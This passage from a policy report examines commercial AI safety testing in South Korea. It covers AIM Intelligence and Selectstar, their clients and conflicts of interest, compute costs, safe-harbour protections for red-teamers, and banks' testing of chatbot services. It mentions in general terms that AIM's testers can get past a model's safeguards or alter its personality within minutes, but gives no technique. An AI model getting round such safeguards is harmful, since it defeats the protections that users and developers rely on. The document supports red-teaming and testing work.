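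Companies have a strong reason to avoid testing if they can be penalized for the flaws it uncovers. This is also where their interest differs most from the public's, because a flaw exists whether or not anybody looks for it. Regulators could promise not to fine a developer for a flaw that a test uncovers if the developer reports it promptly and repairs it. The developer should remain liable to anyone the flaw harms. Otherwise companies could use shallow audits to avoid liability, the danger that Brundage and colleagues see in broad protection from lawsuits.

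### Two South Korean testing firms

AIM Intelligence and Selectstar are among the South Korean companies that sell AI testing. AIM attacks models and applications to find their weaknesses, and sells filters that block such attacks. At the October seminar in Seoul, its vice president, Lee Han-ul, called for independent national testing. Selectstar mainly tests the finished services that companies offer, whereas the Korean AISI looks for dangerous abilities in the models, as 정 describes. ETNews' *[AI 세이프가드] ③ “대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장* (2026) gives an example of a mistake Selectstar tries to catch, in which a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a loan is available.

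The companies supplied most of the figures below, as reported by 김 and in a July ZDNet Korea interview with Selectstar's chief executive, Kim Se-yeop. Details of AIM's clients and investors come from *"투자사가 고객"...에임인텔리전스, LG전자·네이버 D2SF서 투자 유치* (방, 2026).

| | AIM Intelligence | Selectstar |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Models, AI agents and the software built on them | Chatbots and agents, including their separate components |
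| Clients | Companies in finance, telecoms and manufacturing, and public bodies | NH NongHyup, Woori and Shinhan banks, among others |
| Scale | More than 60 models attacked; filters in services with about 12 million users | 131 standard measures; 18 evaluation specialists among 170 staff |
| Investors | Samsung's venture arm, LG Electronics, and the venture arms of Hyundai and Naver | Salesforce, among others |

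AIM's client counts are not entirely consistent. In June it reported more than 20 corporate clients at home and abroad, but in September its technology chief, Park Ha-eon, spoke of about 20 companies abroad alone. The firm may have grown quickly or changed how it counts. Park also said that AIM's testers could get past the safeguards of even the model with the best safety rating, or alter its personality, within ten minutes. That fits the Forum's remark about superficial training, but AIM sells filters and so benefits when clients worry about safeguards.

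The South Korean company Selectstar has about as many evaluation specialists as Apollo Research has staff. South Korea therefore has private testers who could contribute to a national programme, but their published work is mostly about customer service. They would need training, and some would need security clearances, before they could judge whether a model could help someone attack the power grid.

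**Dependence on clients.** Both firms earn money from companies whose AI they test, and some of AIM's clients are also its shareholders. LG Electronics is developing robot security with AIM, while Hyundai's and Naver's venture arms have arranged product trials within their groups. These ties could become a problem if the government hired AIM to test national models, because LG's AI research company is still in the national model programme, though Naver's cloud company has lost its place. AIM could disclose the ties and leave models from those groups to another tester.

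Foreign sales would also make the firms less dependent on a few Korean conglomerates. Selectstar has an American office and is preparing to open one in Japan. In October, Kim took part in an ETNews round table on how South Korea could turn AI safety into an export advantage.

**Access to foreign models.** In October, ZDNet Korea reported that AIM had become a "Select Partner" of OpenAI. AIM combines its own attack tool, Stinger, with an OpenAI model that searches code for flaws, and its experts review the results. The partnership helps AIM examine its clients' software, but the announcement mentions no right to test OpenAI's models before release. The partnership also gives AIM a reason to stay on good terms with a developer whose models it may have to criticise. If the US government restricted foreign access again, AIM could lose both a model it tests and a tool it uses for testing.

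Testing firms often use a large AI model to grade answers, and they pay each time they repeat a test. 김 reports that Selectstar used 2,500 scenarios to check an AI version of the children's character Baby Shark before an exhibition opened in Seoul in August. Scoring 2,500 answers on ten measures each would take 25,000 gradings, which a firm would have to repeat whenever the client changed the service. In the Baby Shark test, the character blocked about 99 per cent of inappropriate content; at that rate, about one in a hundred attempts to provoke it would still produce a bad reply.

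Selectstar reduced the cost by building a small grading model, E-Star 12B. The company says the model grades 96 per cent as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It can also run inside a bank's own network, which matters because security rules prevent some financial companies from sending data to an outside AI service.

A company with a small grader still needs enough computing power to run a large open-weight model. The 64 processors needed for Kimi K3 would cost about $5.4 million a year at the price in South Korea's budget, while AIM's main investment round in April raised about 10 billion won ($6.8 million). Renting the processors for two weeks would cost about $210,000, so several firms could afford to take turns using one set of machines. The government could run a shared facility at the Korean AISI or give testers computing credits. It already provides processors to the companies in its national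 model programme, but firms testing those companies' models need computing power too. Public credits would be better than a developer's because testers would not be using free credits from the company they were investigating, as METR did with OpenAI.

Selectstar has 18 evaluation specialists, so it would lose more than 5 per cent of its expertise in evaluation if one left for a larger company. No good public figures show how often this happens in South Korea. Testing organisations can also recruit from the large companies, as Britain's institute did from Google DeepMind.

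### Testers who risk a ban

An adversarial tester asks a model to do things that the developer forbids, so careful testing can look like misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, in effect threatening testers with bans or legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a 2024 study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. It adds that companies often block research through restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws. Some developers may have improved their policies since the study.

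A ban from using a developer's model would hurt a commercial tester more than a university researcher, because the researcher might lose one project, while a firm like AIM could lose the ability to test that model for all its clients.

Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a legal version, in which companies promise not to sue, and a technical version, in which they promise not to close testers' accounts. In return, testers must not harm users, violate their privacy or disrupt the company's business. More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the idea in an open letter in March 2024. The technical version would be more useful to a Korean firm from day to day, because a closed account stops its work immediately.

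American law gives testers only partial protection. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But companies can still sue. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that copyright law probably still bans breaking digital locks for AI research with no security purpose. A researcher who breaks a lock to test a model for bias may therefore face more legal risk than one who does so to test whether data can be stolen.

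The new state laws do not fill the gap, because none of the ten measures that Disclose.io reviewed contains a safe harbour. The measures do not penalise researchers, but they require developers to reduce the risk of cyber attacks, which gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, since developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law has the best wording for other countries to copy. It defines a cyber attack as access without permission or beyond the permission given, so an authorised test does not count as one. But the law does not stop a developer from treating the test as misuse.

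In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise testing and protect testers from legal action. Developers are free not to adopt it. It builds on a similar promise for ordinary software from 2022, which HackerOne says companies have widely adopted. HackerOne runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, so it would gain business if the idea spread, though that does not make the promise less useful.

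A country could give testers firmer protection through its purchasing contracts. Its national institute would keep a list of approved testers, and each supplier would agree not to close those testers' accounts for tests that followed the rules. South Korea could apply this to the AI services that its ministries and public hospitals buy. Firms testing other models would still depend on the developer tolerating their tests.

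### Companies that only see the service

A bank that uses a foreign model over the internet can see the model's replies but cannot check how the developer made it or what the latest update changed. It is hard to say how many companies, in South Korea or elsewhere, test a model before using it, because the available evidence is mostly individual cases. The best-documented Korean users are banks, which have more money and stricter regulators than most companies.

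NH NongHyup Bank used Selectstar's software to test an AI system that answers employees' questions about banking. Kim told ZDNet Korea that the evaluation took 50 minutes and would have taken 60 days by hand. Selectstar sells the software, so the comparison may be generous, but the time saved still matters because models change often. A 60-day evaluation of Fable 5 that began at its launch would have finished after the model was outdated.

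A bank that can finish a test in an hour can repeat it every night to look for changes, but the test needs enough questions to detect them. If an update raises a chatbot's error rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the expected number of errors in a test of 100 questions rises from two to four, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test of 2,500 questions, it rises from 50 to 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. The bank would then know that something had changed, but not what, and it could still miss a change that none of its questions covered.

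Regulation probably encouraged the banks to test. South Korea's financial authorities created a way for banks to use outside AI services and relaxed rules that had kept banks' internal networks separate. Woori Bank then used Selectstar's software in a security check by the Financial Security Institute. A health or education ministry could likewise ask for test results before a hospital or school connects a model to sensitive records. It could also negotiate standard terms for notice of model updates, because a small clinic is unlikely to get them from a foreign developer on its own.

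AIM designed its October service partly for the many users who lack the staff to act on a test result. The service assesses each flaw by the permissions and data involved, ranks the repairs, and supplies evidence that lets engineers reproduce the problem. A company with no engineers would still have to hire someone to make the repairs.

AIM's filtering system, Starfort, offers protection that does not depend on understanding the model. It runs on the client's own computers and checks messages to and from the model. It can hide personal information before a message reaches an outside AI service, and limit what an agent may do. The client still has to trust the filter, but can change or remove it without the model developer's permission.

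Small companies can also share test results. On 30 November, 김 reported that Selectstar had published a leaderboard comparing models on performance and safety. It shows the models' answers and their results for different types of risk, so a company can check whether a high score applies to its own kind of work. The results may become outdated when a developer updates its model, and they cannot cover how each company sets up the model.

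The founder of AIDX, a testing firm in Singapore, also says in 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* that a service built with a safe model is not necessarily safe. AIDX has about 10,000 test cases, sorted by risks such as threatening content, cultural bias and leaks of personal information. Users can choose a model and version and run the relevant tests.

In 2025 the Singapore government's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, which examined real services. The pairing gives the organisations expertise they lack and the testers practical experience, without requiring special access from a foreign developer. But companies that volunteer for such a scheme are probably more careful than average, and tests of their services show little about what the underlying model could do for an attacker.

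South Korea could run a similar scheme with the firms it already has, starting with hospitals and local governments that have few security staff. The state could pay part of the cost if the testers give the Korean AISI their test cases and a record of the failures they find. The institute could then warn other users of the same model and use the test cases to check the next update.
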